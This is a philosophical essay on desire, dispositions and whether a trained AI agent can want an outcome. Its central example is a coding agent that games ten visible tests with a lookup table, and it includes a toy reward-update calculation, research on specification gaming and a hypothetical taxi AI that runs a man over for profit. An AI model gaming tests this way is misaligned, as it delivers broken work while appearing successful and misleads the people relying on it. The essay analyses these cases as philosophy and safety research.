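# Whether a trained agent can pursue a specified outcome without the dispositions that reliably produce it

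## The question, its terms and a worked example

Engineers train many AI systems by scoring results. They specify an outcome, such as winning a game or passing a set of software tests, but not a method. They let the system try things and adjust it so that whatever scored well becomes more likely. People who reach such outcomes usually rely on skills and traits that took years to develop. A trained system may reach the outcome without them, or may find something else that earns the same score. Does such a system want the outcome, and which of the usual skills and traits would it need in order to want it? Philosophical work on desire and virtue bears on both questions, as do experiments with AI systems.

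Suppose designers ask their coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software, for a program that converts dates from one format to another. They supply ten tests, each of which gives the program a date and compares the output with the right answer. The agent's score is the share of tests its program passes.

Suppose the agent has two strategies. In the careful strategy, it works out the conversion rules, writes code for them and checks the result. This program passes nine of the ten tests, failing on one odd date, and works on 90% of untested inputs. In the other strategy, the agent special-cases the tests. It reads the ten test inputs and writes a program that looks up their expected answers and guesses crudely at everything else. This program passes all ten tests and works on 5% of untested inputs.

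The specified outcome is the result that the written objective names and scores, which here is that the tests pass. The intended outcome is the result the designers wanted, a program that converts dates. Special-casing fully achieves the specified outcome but almost none of the intended one. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses its title phrase for behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, and compares it to a student copying another's homework instead of learning the material. Many researchers call this reward hacking. It also happens outside invented examples, and *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) reports it in commercial coding agents.

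### How reward changes the agent

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by scoring its attempts at a task. The agent's policy is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. This rule is held in the agent's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In the invented case, the policy consists of two probabilities, one for each strategy. The grader assigns the score, and here it is the test suite. In other settings it may be a person, a monitor, or a reward model, which is a second AI system that predicts how people would rate the work. The reward is the number from the grader that training uses to make behaviour more or less likely. The agent learns only from how well its own attempts scored, and is never shown a correct program.

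A toy version of the update is easy to compute. After each round, multiply the probability of each strategy by *e* to the power of its reward, then rescale so that the two probabilities add up to 1. Special-casing earns 1.0 and careful programming earns 0.9, so each round multiplies the odds of special-casing against careful programming by *e* to the power of 0.1, or about 1.105. Let those odds start at 1 to 99. After *n* updates they stand at

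odds = (1/99) × *e*^(0.1*n*)

and they reach 1 when *n* = ln 99 ÷ 0.1, which is about 46. A further 46 updates bring them to 99 to 1.

Over the same 92 updates, the agent's average test score rises from 90.1% to 99.9%, while the share of unseen inputs on which its programs work falls from about 89% to about 6%. A designer who watched only the score would see steady improvement. The calculation doesn't use the 90% and 5% figures for unseen inputs, and a 10-point gap in the score is enough to determine the result.

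The toy update is a simple case of a real algorithm, natural policy gradient. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) describes the algorithm as multiplying each action's probability by *e* raised to the product of a step size and the action's value, which is the total reward the agent can expect after taking that action. The toy agent makes one choice and receives one reward, so each action's value equals its reward, and the step size is 1. With a step size of 0.1, the agent would need about 460 updates instead of 46.

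Plain policy gradient, a simpler related method, moves in the same direction and reaches the same end point, but it starts more slowly. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) derives updates whose size also depends on how probable the action already is, so they are small while a strategy is rare. With a step size of 1, and averaging over the agent's choices, special-casing would need roughly 540 updates to reach even odds.

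Under the multiplicative rule, a strategy with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero however long training lasts, because any multiple of zero is zero. *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient* (2026) states that, in general, the update keeps every action the current policy allows and adds none, which is why the algorithm starts from a policy that gives all actions an equal chance. If the invented agent had never special-cased a test, no reward could have strengthened the practice. An agent's dispositions therefore depend on what it happened to try as well as on what the grader rewards.

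Selection by score can have the same effect without any training. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build large programs against visible tests, then ran hidden tests on the results. In one attempt at a compiler (a program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run), the search procedure had already produced a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It instead selected a lookup table that passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Exploits this blatant were rare in their runs.

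Krakovna and colleagues put the fault in the specification, not the algorithm. They point out that from the standpoint of algorithm design such behaviour is a good sign, since the agent found a way to meet the objective exactly as specified. Rewarding the method as well as the result is not always safe, because a chess program that earns points for capturing pieces may learn to capture them and still lose the game. Designers therefore have sound reasons for scoring outcomes alone, but doing so leaves the agent with whatever dispositions training happens to produce.

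### What a disposition is

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, whether or not those conditions ever arise. A glass in a cupboard is fragile even though nobody has dropped it. Each disposition has a trigger, which philosophers usually call a stimulus, and a manifestation, which is the behavior that results. For fragility, the stimulus is roughly being struck and the manifestation is breaking.

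Virtues and other character traits fit the same pattern. In *Vices, Virtues, and Dispositions*, Azzano and Raimondi (2023) describe Luigi, who speaks kindly of his colleagues. He is not generous if he does so only once or only to advance himself, but if he is generous, he remains so while reading alone in his room. A single act is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a trait. Likewise, an agent that has produced one good program may not be disposed to produce good programs.

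The natural way to define a disposition is by a conditional. *Finkish Dispositions* (Lewis 1997) states this simple conditional analysis, which it rejects, as follows: a thing is disposed at a time to give a response to a stimulus if and only if it would give that response if it underwent the stimulus at that time. On this analysis, the coding agent is disposed to check unusual dates after finishing a draft if and only if it would check them if it finished a draft.

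The trouble comes from cases where something interferes with the disposition. A fragile glass wrapped in packing material survives when struck. It seems wrong to say that the glass has stopped being fragile, yet the conditional "it would break if struck" is now false. The packing masks the disposition by blocking the process that leads from the blow to the break, without changing the glass itself. *Teleological Dispositions* (Kroll, 2017) gives the example of a poison, which is disposed to kill even though a victim who takes the antidote in time will live. A coding agent's disposition can be masked too. Suppose an agent tends to check unusual dates, but its operators end every session as soon as the first draft is done. The agent never checks the dates, but it would if the operators lifted the time limit.

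Other kinds of interference also make the analysis fail. Lewis imagines a sorcerer who watches over a fragile glass, resolved to make it unbreakable the instant anything strikes it. The glass's fragility is finkish, meaning that it would vanish if put to the test. An agent's disposition to special-case tests would be finkish if a monitor swapped in different parameters the moment the agent opened the test file. The analysis also fails for mimics, which lack a disposition but would show its usual effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Dispositions* (2006) repeats a case in which a styrofoam dish, which is not fragile, would break if struck because a man who hates the sound would tear it apart. A careless coding agent mimics a careful one if a separate program repairs its work before anyone sees it.

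Under Lewis's own repair, a thing has the disposition if it has some internal property that would join with the stimulus to cause the response, provided the thing kept that property for long enough after the stimulus. For a trained agent, the property would be some feature of its parameters. This handles the case of the monitor that swaps parameters, because the swap removes the property, but not the case of the time limit, where the agent keeps all its parameters and still never checks. Schlosser (2018), in *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, grants that masks defeat Lewis's version and proposes a reformulation to avoid them.

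Other philosophers keep the simple analysis and redescribe the cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Choi and Gundersen hold that the packed glass is no longer disposed to break when struck, but is disposed to break when struck without its packing. This view is consistent, but it makes comparing agents awkward. Two copies of one coding agent with identical parameters would have different dispositions because one ran under a time limit. It seems better to say that both copies have the same disposition and that the limit masks it in one of them. If we use the term this way, good behaviour under close control is weak evidence about what an agent is disposed to do without that control.

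### Reliable over which situations?

Whether a disposition "reliably produces" an outcome depends on the range of situations considered. Manley and Wasserman include this range in their definition of a disposition. They say a thing is disposed to respond in certain conditions if it would do so in a suitable proportion of the specific cases that fall under those conditions. A glass can be fragile by this definition even if packing material or someone watching over it would sometimes prevent it from breaking, because in most cases where it is struck, it has no such protection. The definition also allows for degrees of fragility, because one glass can break in more of the cases than another.

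Which of the two date programs is more reliable depends on the range of dates considered. The careful program is right 90% of the time on both the ten tested dates and unseen dates. The lookup program is right on all ten tested dates but only 5% of unseen ones. Suppose a share *q* of real requests repeat the tested dates. The lookup program is then right on a share *q* + 0.05(1 − *q*) of requests, which exceeds the careful program's 90% once *q* passes 0.85 ÷ 0.95, or about 89%. The lookup program is therefore more reliable in an office where almost all requests are for the same ten dates.

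The reliability of a program is also separate from that of the agent that wrote it. The lookup program fails on new dates, but special-casing, the tendency to read the tests and copy out their answers, works on any task whose tests the agent can read. It fails when the designers hide the tests. When the tests are visible, special-casing achieves the specified outcome more reliably than careful programming, passing all ten tests rather than nine. The "usual dispositions" for an outcome are the skills and traits that normally bring it about, as careful programming does for working software. They need not be the most reliable way to achieve the outcome as specified.

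The encyclopedia entry emphasizes a problem with proportions. There are infinitely many possible cases, some matter more than others, and it is hard to see what determines their weights. For a deployed program, a log of past requests provides workable weights, but not for situations that no one has met yet, which are often the ones people have in mind when they ask whether an agent is reliable.

### Three questions about the agent

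Passing ten tests does not settle whether the agent wants the specified outcome, because the toy update would have made special-casing common whether or not passing tests mattered to the agent in any sense. The answer depends largely on what wanting is. On some accounts, wanting an outcome is itself a disposition to do what one believes will bring it about.

An agent that special-cases the tests may or may not want the intended outcome, a working date converter. It might want the tests to pass and not care about dates. Or it might want a working converter but mistakenly believe that users will only ever enter the ten dates in the tests. It would behave the same way during training in both cases.

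Which of the usual dispositions could an agent lack and still want either outcome? Careful programming involves knowing the language, testing unusual inputs, persisting after a failure, and being ready to change the code when the output looks wrong. Some of these seem unnecessary for wanting a program to work. Beginners, for example, want their programs to work but don't know how to test them. It is harder to say that an agent wants a working program if even obvious signs of failure would never change what it does.

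Whether someone wants an outcome can vary independently of whether they have the dispositions that usually produce it. Four examples of programmers illustrate this. In each, the outcome is a working payroll program.

| | Has the usual dispositions | Lacks the usual dispositions |
|---|---|---|
| **Wants the outcome** | A skilled programmer wants the staff to receive the right pay and tests every unusual case. | A beginner wants the staff to receive the right pay but does not know how to test the program. |
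| **Does not want the outcome** | A contractor tests carefully out of long habit and would not mind if the client threw the program away. | A bored temp pastes in the answers that the tests expect and goes home. |

An agent's place in the table depends on which outcome is specified. If the outcome is that the tests pass, the special-casing agent may belong with the beginner, because it may want that result and gets it without careful programming. If the outcome is a working program, the same agent looks more like the temp, unless it has made the mistake about users described above. The contractor illustrates the opposite risk, that an agent could acquire every habit of careful work from training and still not want the outcome the work is meant to produce.

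## Wanting as a disposition to act

Many philosophers hold that wanting is a tendency to act. The best-known statement of this idea is in Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957): "The primitive sign of wanting is trying to get." As a definition this would be too narrow, because people want plenty of things they aren't trying to get. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Janet, who craves a yellow mango but has run out and isn't willing to go shopping. She would try to get one if it were more convenient. The simplest fix is to define wanting an outcome as being disposed to act so as to bring it about.

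This version still counts some unwanted outcomes as wanted and misses some real wants. A woman with a stutter is disposed to stutter, but she doesn't want to. A sick man who takes a worthless remedy wants to get well, although nothing he is disposed to do would cure him.

Robert Stalnaker's *Inquiry* (1984) deals with the sick man by adding a clause about beliefs. In his formula, to desire that P, where P is any outcome a sentence can describe, is to be "disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about ...". Atheist Ethicist's philosophy blog post *On Desire 2018. Part 02* (2018) quotes this formula from an essay by the philosopher Graham Oddie. The remedy would cure the man if his beliefs were true, so he counts as wanting to get well whether or not it works in the actual world.

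The clause also means that the same act can express different desires. A woman stirs white powder into a friend's coffee. In a world where her beliefs are true, the friend gets a sweet drink if she believes the powder is sugar, and dies if she believes it is arsenic. An observer who saw only the stirring couldn't tell what she wanted. Van Rooy, in *Some analyses of pro-attitudes*, restates this conception and notes that it constrains what one can say about a person's desires but leaves several analyses open.

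The formula is correct only if "tend to bring it about" means something like "make it more likely". A patient who takes a drug that he thinks has a 5% chance of working surely wants to recover, but the drug will probably fail even if his beliefs are true.

### Direction of fit

Stalnaker's formula describes what someone with a desire would do. Michael Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, describes what kind of mental state a desire is by contrasting it with belief, a contrast philosophers call direction of fit. As Lauria and Deonna (2017) explain it in *The Nature of Desire*, a belief ought to fit the way things are, whereas a desire calls for things to be made to fit it. A belief that doesn't match the world should therefore change, but it would be a mistake to drop a desire merely because it is unsatisfied.

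Smith replaces the metaphor with a claim about what happens to each state when a person perceives that p is false. A belief that p tends to disappear, while a desire that p tends to last and disposes the person to make p true. For example, when a programmer sees a wrong figure on a payslip, she tends to lose her belief that the payroll program works, but she still wants it to work, and that desire disposes her to fix the code.

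Smith uses this account to argue that belief alone never moves anyone to act. He reasons that having a motivating reason involves having a goal, that having a goal means being in a state that the world must fit, and that desire is the only state of that kind. A motivating reason explains an action without necessarily justifying it. One example, from MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, is a person who keeps standing on someone's foot. He has a normative reason to get off, but his motivating reason for staying is that he wants to hurt the other person and believes that standing there hurts them.

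In *Clearing conceptual space for cognitivist motivational internalism*, Bromwich (2009) disputes the claim that only desires fill this role. She agrees that no state could tend both to vanish and to last when a person perceives that p is false. But she argues that a belief that p could tend to vanish in that situation and still dispose the person to bring about something else, q. For example, someone who believes that adultery is wrong is disposed to be faithful, not to make adultery wrong. If Bromwich is right, an agent's beliefs might dispose it to bring about an outcome without a separate desire. A dispositionalist can accept this and count such a belief as one way of wanting the outcome, though "want" then covers more than Smith intended. Other theories of desire give judgement a larger role.

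### The argument from false belief

The dispositional account supports an argument that an agent can want an outcome without being disposed to do what would actually produce it:

1. To want an outcome, an agent must have some disposition to try to bring it about.
2. What the agent tries depends on what it believes would bring the outcome about.
3. Those beliefs can be false, and an agent with true beliefs can lack the skill to act on them.
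4. So an agent can want an outcome without the dispositions that in fact bring it about.

The first premise is controversial, but few people would dispute the third, and the second adds little to Stalnaker's clause. The conclusion also leaves open how many of the usual dispositions an agent could lack at once, for which a bungler is a good test case.

A beginner working on a payroll program wants the staff to receive the right pay. She believes that a program is correct if it runs without error messages, so whenever a message appears, she deletes the line that caused it. One of those lines subtracts income tax, so the program ends up running without messages and overpaying everyone. Without a clause about beliefs, the account would imply that she wants the pay to be wrong, because that is what she is disposed to bring about. Under Stalnaker's formula, what she wants depends on what her actions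 would bring about if her beliefs were true. If every program that ran without error messages were correct, her deletions would fix the payroll, so she counts as wanting the right pay.

She can make mistakes and still want the right pay, but only up to a point. Suppose a colleague shows her an overpaid payslip and explains what went wrong, and she goes on deleting lines. She may still think that deleting them helps. But on Smith's account, beliefs tend to give way to contrary evidence, so if no evidence ever changes her mind, it is doubtful that she believes this at all. Or she may have accepted the explanation and carried on anyway, in which case she is no longer doing what she believes will get the pay right. One afternoon of this would prove little, since these are only tendencies. But if she never changed course, wanting the right pay would no longer explain what she does.

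So, on this account, an agent that can act and wants an outcome must tend to revise its beliefs about the means when the evidence goes against them, and to change what it does when those beliefs change. Good programmers have both tendencies. They also have a great deal of technique, which the account doesn't require.

The weak-willed person has the opposite problem. He knows how to finish the payroll program and knows he would have to stop watching videos to do it, but he keeps watching. If wanting is a disposition to do what one believes will work, he may seem not to want to finish.

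The dispositionalist replies that the weak-willed man is disposed to finish his code, but a stronger disposition prevents this one from showing. In *Getting what you want*, Grant and Phillips-Brown describe Portia, who wants to buy a Porsche and is disposed to buy one, but doesn't because she also wants to avoid financial ruin. Portia is prudent rather than weak-willed, but a rival desire prevents action in the same way in both cases. The reply must also make a prediction, since otherwise one could credit anybody with any desire and blame rival desires for the lack of action. If the videos stop working, the weak-willed man should drift back to his code. If he never does, even when nothing else appeals to him, the dispositionalist should conclude that he doesn't want to finish.

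Depression is a harder case. Smith says it can remove people's motivation without changing their view of what is worth doing. On his account, a depressed programmer may still judge that she ought to finish the program but no longer want to. Bromwich objects that Smith only assumes the judgement survives. She cites clinical research that associates depression with irrational thoughts and an unduly negative view of oneself and one's future. Lauria and Deonna mention a third possibility, that severe depression impairs motivation but leaves the desire in place. A dispositionalist can accept this by treating the illness as a mask, which keeps the disposition from showing in the way that packing keeps a fragile glass from breaking. That description is more convincing if the person resumes the same projects when the illness lifts.

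Inaction can also show that a desire is narrower than it sounds. In Grant and Phillips-Brown's main example, Millie is eating a cookie and says that she wants some milk, but the only milk in the refrigerator is spoiled, and she doesn't drink it. They argue that Millie has no disposition to drink spoiled milk. They reject the explanation that she is disposed to drink it but held back by her desire not to be sick, as Portia is by her fear of ruin. Millie does want to drink milk, but only some ways of drinking it would satisfy her desire.

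Designers who say they want the tests to pass are often in Millie's position. They have no inclination to accept a lookup table, even if they believe nothing else will pass. An agent could also want the tests to pass and have no disposition to special-case them.

### Creatures that cannot act

According to the first premise, wanting requires some disposition to try. Galen Strawson's *Mental Reality* (1994) offers a counterexample, the Weather Watchers. They are intelligent creatures scattered over a planet's surface, "rooted to the ground, profoundly interested in the local weather" (quoted in Atheist Ethicist, *On Desire 2018. Part 19*, 2018). They have thoughts, emotions and desires. A Watcher may long for sunshine, but it can't do anything to bring it about and has no disposition to try. If such creatures are possible, the first premise is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy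 adds that some real people with neurological injuries may be in a similar condition. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, thinks that the counterexample succeeds and that a disposition to act can't be the core of wanting.

Masking helps with only some of these cases. A paralysed man may still have everything in him that used to make him reach for a glass of water, because the damage is further along the nerves. The Watchers never had anything in them that would make them act. A dispositionalist can say that they would bring about sunshine if they were able to, but Milligan points out in *Whimsical Desires* that the theory becomes trivial if the conditions for triggering a disposition are too broad, since it will then always be true that people who want something would bring it about if they could. Wood would conduct electricity if it were copper, but nobody concludes that wood is disposed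 to conduct electricity.

A better reply is to ask what counts as acting. Milligan notes that Strawson means overt public behaviour, and the Watchers can think. Suppose a Watcher came to believe that it could drive the clouds away by concentrating on them. If it would then concentrate, it has a disposition to do what it believes will bring sunshine, though it has never had occasion to exercise it. If it wouldn't, even with nothing else competing for its attention, then only its feelings support the claim that it wants the sun. Strawson thinks feelings are enough, since he ties desire to pleasure and displeasure, but dispositionalists disagree, and the example can't settle their disagreement without assuming one of the two views.

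Some dispositionalists would say that the Watchers merely wish for sunshine. The encyclopedia mentions this reply for other desires that action seems unable to serve, such as the desire never to have been born. *Are there passive desires?* (Wall 2009) discusses related desires, such as a parent's desire that her child pass an exam without help. Acting to bring this about seems to prevent it. But this case is less troublesome than it looks, because a parent with that desire would probably act on it by turning away an uncle who offered to write the child's essays.

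The dispositionalist can also limit the first premise to agents that can act. Grant and Phillips-Brown use a principle linking desire to dispositions, and they allow that it might not apply to agents incapable of action, such as the Watchers. This seems right. The first premise is either doubtful or trivial as a claim about every conceivable creature, but it is much more plausible for those that can act. If such an agent believes it has an easy way to get an outcome, has no competing motive, and still never acts, that is strong evidence that it doesn't want the outcome.

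The argument's conclusion holds even if Strawson is right, because his Watchers want sunshine and have no dispositions that would produce it. His example instead challenges the claim that wanting requires at least the two tendencies that the bungler needed.

### The man who turns on radios

Conversely, a disposition to act may not be enough for wanting. Warren Quinn's essay "Putting Rationality in its Place" (1993) describes a man who turns on every radio he sees, though not to hear music or the news. He is in a state that disposes him to turn radios on, and Quinn doubts that this state gives him any reason to do so. In Oddie's version, which Atheist Ethicist quotes, a demon has put a chip in the man's brain that makes him turn on a radio within reach whenever he believes he can. This man fits Stalnaker's formula, but it sounds odd to say that he wants the radios on.

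Several other cases have the same structure. In one from Dennis Stampe, reported in the encyclopedia, a tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault, and the thought unnerves him so much that he becomes disposed to serve that way. Similarly, a man who goes to the dentist expecting pain is disposed to do something that will hurt if his beliefs are true. On a literal reading of Stalnaker's formula, the tennis player wants to double-fault and the patient wants the pain.

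The encyclopedia associates a stricter version of the theory with Smith, in which to desire an outcome is to be disposed to take *whatever* actions one believes are likely to bring it about. The dental patient fails this test because he accepts an anaesthetic. The tennis player doesn't look for other ways to double-fault, and the woman with the stutter doesn't pick difficult words in order to stutter more. Oddie's man probably fails it too, since the chip works on radios within reach and nothing in the story suggests that he would unlock a door to get at another or buy batteries for a dead one.

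Ruth Millikan and David Papineau have proposed a different repair, which ties desires to functions. On this view, a desire is a state whose function is to produce certain actions. The view handles the tennis player well, because causing a double fault isn't the function of a belief about double-faulting. It is less clear that the view handles the chip, because the chip's function is to turn on radios, though this is not a problem if only biological functions count.

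Quinn's case is more difficult if the man is resourceful. Suppose he unlocks doors, buys batteries, gives up his lunch to reach a radio across town, and tries something else when the first method fails. Under the stricter formula, he wants radios to be on, which no longer sounds odd, although his desire seems pointless. The dispositionalist can say Quinn has shown that the man's state explains what he does without justifying it, so it provides a motivating reason but not a normative one.

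This may not satisfy Quinn's supporters. In a chapter of Lauria and Deonna's volume, Daniel Friedrich asks why being disposed to move in some direction should make it rational to move that way at all. He argues that acting on a desire makes at least minimal sense from the agent's own point of view, and that a bare disposition doesn't seem to provide even that. He explicitly sets aside whether the agent has a good reason. Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker disagree in the same volume, arguing that people need not value what they want. The disagreement is about whether a state must make an action look sensible to the agent to count as a desire. If it must, the dispositional account is incomplete. If "wanting" means whatever steers an agent's choice of means, then the resourceful man does want radios to be on.

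### Wanting "in the behaviorist sense"

Nate Soares (2023) applies a related idea to AI systems in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI. He says that an AI wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it causes that outcome from many different starting points and despite many kinds of obstacles. He makes no claim about what goes on inside the AI. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start talking about its goals if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. A chess program that wins however its opponent plays already wants checkmate, in this sense, to some small degree.

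Soares argues that this kind of wanting goes with the ability to do long tasks, such as new large-scale engineering projects. Long tasks involve surprises. A system that switched to a new target after each surprise would miss its original one, so a system that succeeds must keep returning to its target. In 2023, some people noticed that language models were poor at long tasks, and some noticed that the models didn't seem to want much. In his view, these were more or less the same observation. He calls the connection almost tautological.

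He also claims, with what he says is even less argument, that the system need not want the thing it was trained on. Early humans behaved as though they wanted to leave as many descendants as possible. When later humans invented birth control, it became clear that people had wanted things like good meals and admiring friends, which used to go together with leaving descendants.

Soares's definition, unlike Stalnaker's, has no clause about beliefs and depends on success. The beginner who deletes lines from the payroll program wants the right pay by Stalnaker's definition but not by Soares's, because nothing she does brings it about. In Soares's sense, no agent can want an outcome without dispositions that reliably produce it, but it could lack the usual ones. An agent that didn't program carefully would still want its tests to pass, in this sense, if it got them to pass by special-casing them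 and found a way to do so whenever someone moved or locked the test files.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in the comments on *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*. He agreed that more powerful systems are more likely to want things in this sense, but he thought Soares was overstating the connection. For example, suppose a system is very good at saying which action would most increase some quantity X. If a computer carried out its answers, and the system were queried again after every setback, the combination would work around obstacles to X. If someone asked about Y instead, it would work towards Y. Such a system could complete long tasks, but the target would come from the person asking.

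A defender of the post answered that suitably trained and prompted language models do want things, especially inside software that lets them act repeatedly, and that wanting is a matter of degree. This is a reasonable use of the word, but it makes Soares's claim less alarming, because a want that lasts only as long as an instruction is easier to control than one that survives a change of instructions. The argument about surprises shows only that a system needs a steady target during a task, not that the target outlasts the task.

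The participants also disagreed about how strong the claim was. The title mentions only a correlation, while the post says that success at long tasks without more wanting would be a contradiction, or "at least an extreme surprise". A reviewer who later voted against including the post in the forum's selection for 2023 thought its main points were correct but obvious, and complained that it ignored reasons for hope. For example, an AI could want to finish a long task and also want to act with integrity, and the second desire could outweigh the first where they conflict. Portia's desires interact in the same way. A system's persistence at a task is therefore poor evidence of what it would do when the task conflicts with something else it wants.

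### The verdict on the coding agent

Whether the coding agent that looks up the answers to ten tests wants them to pass depends on what it believes and whether its behaviour follows those beliefs. The toy agent is the easiest to judge because its policy is just two probabilities. It has no beliefs about what makes tests pass, so it can't be disposed to do whatever it believes will make them pass. Its tendency to special-case is more like the stutter than like a desire, even after training has raised the probability of special-casing to 99%.

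A more capable agent, which reads instructions and plans its work, may have beliefs or something that functions like them. Suppose it believes a lookup table will pass the tests, but would work out the conversion rules if it learned that the graders would use hidden tests. Then it wants the specified outcome, which is for the tests to pass, even though it skipped careful programming this time.

Suppose instead that the agent believes users will enter only the ten tested dates. If that were true, the lookup program would always be right, so by Stalnaker's formula the agent may want a working converter even though its program fails on 95% of untested inputs. The stricter version also requires the agent to rewrite the program if it learns that users enter other dates. An agent that kept the lookup table after learning this, and would keep it even if it expected hidden tests, would have only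 a habit of special-casing. Experimenters have run similar tests on animals and models.

On the dispositional account, an agent can want a working converter even if it is ignorant, clumsy and wrong about its users, but not if it is indifferent to what it has learned. If it knows that the program fails on ordinary dates, believes that it could easily fix the fault and has no competing aim, but would still deliver the lookup table, it doesn't want a working converter, whatever it tells the user.

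## Wanting as reward, as judgement and as interpretation

The example of the man who turns on every radio he sees helped to persuade some philosophers that a disposition to act isn't enough for wanting. They have tried to explain wanting by what an organism learns from, or by what it sees as good. Others still start from behaviour, but hold that an agent's wants are those that would best explain the whole pattern of its behaviour. Each view has different implications for the coding agent and for a network whose training has ended.

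### Wanting as what drives learning

Fred Dretske suggested in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) that an animal's desires determine which outcomes it learns from. Timothy Schroeder developed this idea into a full theory in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), and defended it again with Nomy Arpaly in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory holds that an organism desires p if it uses representations of p to drive reward-based learning, an unconscious kind of learning in which behaviour becomes more likely after it has turned out well. Arpaly and Schroeder's theory is about intrinsic desires, in which something is wanted at least partly for its own sake. Instrumental desires, such as wanting a bus ticket, come from intrinsic desires together with beliefs about how to satisfy them.

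In *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, Pober (2024) retells Arpaly and Schroeder's example of Juan, who is learning to dance. His partner moves towards him, he steps back in time, and she smiles. If Juan's brain responds to the smile with a positive learning signal, he becomes more likely to make the same step next time. On this theory he wants her to smile, probably because he wants her approval for its own sake and a smile is one form of it. Arpaly and Schroeder use "reward" for the smile itself, not for a number it earns.

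The learning signal is the difference between the reward Juan's brain receives and the reward it expected. If it expected 0.2 and received 0.7, the signal is +0.5. Once it expects 0.7, the same smile produces no signal. He still wants her to smile, though, since a frown would now produce a negative signal. Schroeder therefore identifies a lasting desire with how the reward system is organised, not with any particular signal.

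The case for the theory is partly empirical. People recognise desires by their effects, such as action, pleasure and wandering thoughts. Schroeder argues that a single brain system, which releases dopamine, causes all of these, and that its output is a form of learning. He concludes that desires are learning mechanisms. Carolyn Morillo started from the same system and concluded that desires are episodes of pleasure. The evidence seems to favour Schroeder, because some drugs cause pleasure without acting on this system, and rats that have lost it can still enjoy tastes. But a theory that identifies desire with a brain mechanism depends on getting the neuroscience right, and Pober notes that other researchers doubt whether this system computes reward at all.

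The theory also implies that a creature could want sunny days even if it can't move and doesn't enjoy sunshine or mind clouds, provided that it represents the weather and learns from it in the right way. Unlike Strawson's Weather Watchers, it need not even long for the sun. Many people will find this hard to accept. Schroeder's defenders can reply that science sometimes corrects everyday ideas about what a thing is, as it did when whales turned out not to be fish. This reply is weaker than it looks, because whales kept most of the features by which people had recognised them, while the motionless creature shows none of the effects of desire that led Schroeder to the reward system.

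### Whose reward is it?

When the coding agent trains on the ten date tests, passing them clearly drives its learning. On the reward theory, the agent wants the tests to pass only if its own representation of that outcome helps drive that learning.

The toy agent fails this condition because it doesn't represent anything. A large network may well represent tests and their results. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have internal representations of the world. One of their examples is a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A second program could determine from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

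But a network can represent an outcome without learning from its representation. In the ordinary set-up, the test suite counts the passes and the training software uses that count to update the network, so the update would be the same even if the network misjudged whether the tests had passed. When a dog gets a biscuit for sitting, its owner decides when to give the biscuit, but the dog tastes it and the taste drives the learning. On the reward theory, the dog therefore wants the biscuit. The coding agent receives nothing equivalent to the biscuit, so it is more like a dog whose owner rewires its brain overnight to make sitting more likely.

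Running the tests on the same chip as the network would change nothing if the network's representations still played no part in the update. One could also treat the network, the tests and the training software as a single system. That system registers passes and learns from them, so the theory seems to imply that the whole system wants the tests to pass. This sounds absurd, but a reward theorist who accepts the case of the motionless creature has little basis for rejecting it.

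Pober's revision of the theory somewhat strengthens the agent's case. He identifies desires with expectations of reward rather than responses to reward received. He describes Marge, who has never eaten frog legs and is disgusted by the thought, but tries them and loves them. On the original theory, she seems to have wanted frog legs all along, because her brain was already disposed to find them rewarding. On Pober's version, she starts to want them when her reward system comes to expect reward from them.

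Many training methods include a critic, which estimates how much reward to expect, and base each update on the gap between that estimate and the actual reward. A critic that represented the tests and predicted a high score from passing them would come close to having a desire in Pober's sense. The reward would still come from outside, so Arpaly and Schroeder's version of desire would be harder to satisfy.

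If the agent does satisfy the theory, programming carefully makes no difference to what it intrinsically wants. The same tests would have trained a careful agent and one that special-cases them, so passing the tests would have driven the learning in both, and both would intrinsically want the tests to pass. The careful agent would want working code only as a means, unless something besides the tests had also trained it.

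Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, use Arpaly and Schroeder's account to argue that AI systems can deserve moral criticism. In their example, a self-driving taxi whose main goal is profit runs over a man lying in a narrow lane, because stopping would take time and nobody will find out. They compare the taxi with a human driver who does the same thing for the same reason. On their view, the taxi is blameworthy if its lack of any intrinsic desire for the right or the good explains its behaviour. They don't claim that the taxi deserves punishment.

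The taxi is comparable to the human driver only if it has an aim that explains why it drove on. Lacking good desires isn't enough, because a falling rock lacks them too. If engineers trained the taxi by scoring profit from outside, a reward theorist would have to show that the taxi's own representation of profit had driven the learning before saying that it wanted profit.

### After training stops

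Developers usually stop adjusting a network's parameters before they release it. The released network still writes programs as it did at the end of training, but its results no longer change its parameters. If wanting an outcome means learning from it, the network seems to stop wanting anything once it is released.

Schroeder uses the brain's organisation to explain how people keep their wants while they aren't learning. A sleeping woman wants tea if her brain is organised so that representations of tea would contribute to a learning signal if they occurred. Suppose a drug blocked reward-based learning for an afternoon but did not affect her plans, feelings or efforts. She would still ask for tea, and it would be odd to say she had stopped wanting it. Schroeder could reply that the drug masks her desire but leaves the underlying organisation intact.

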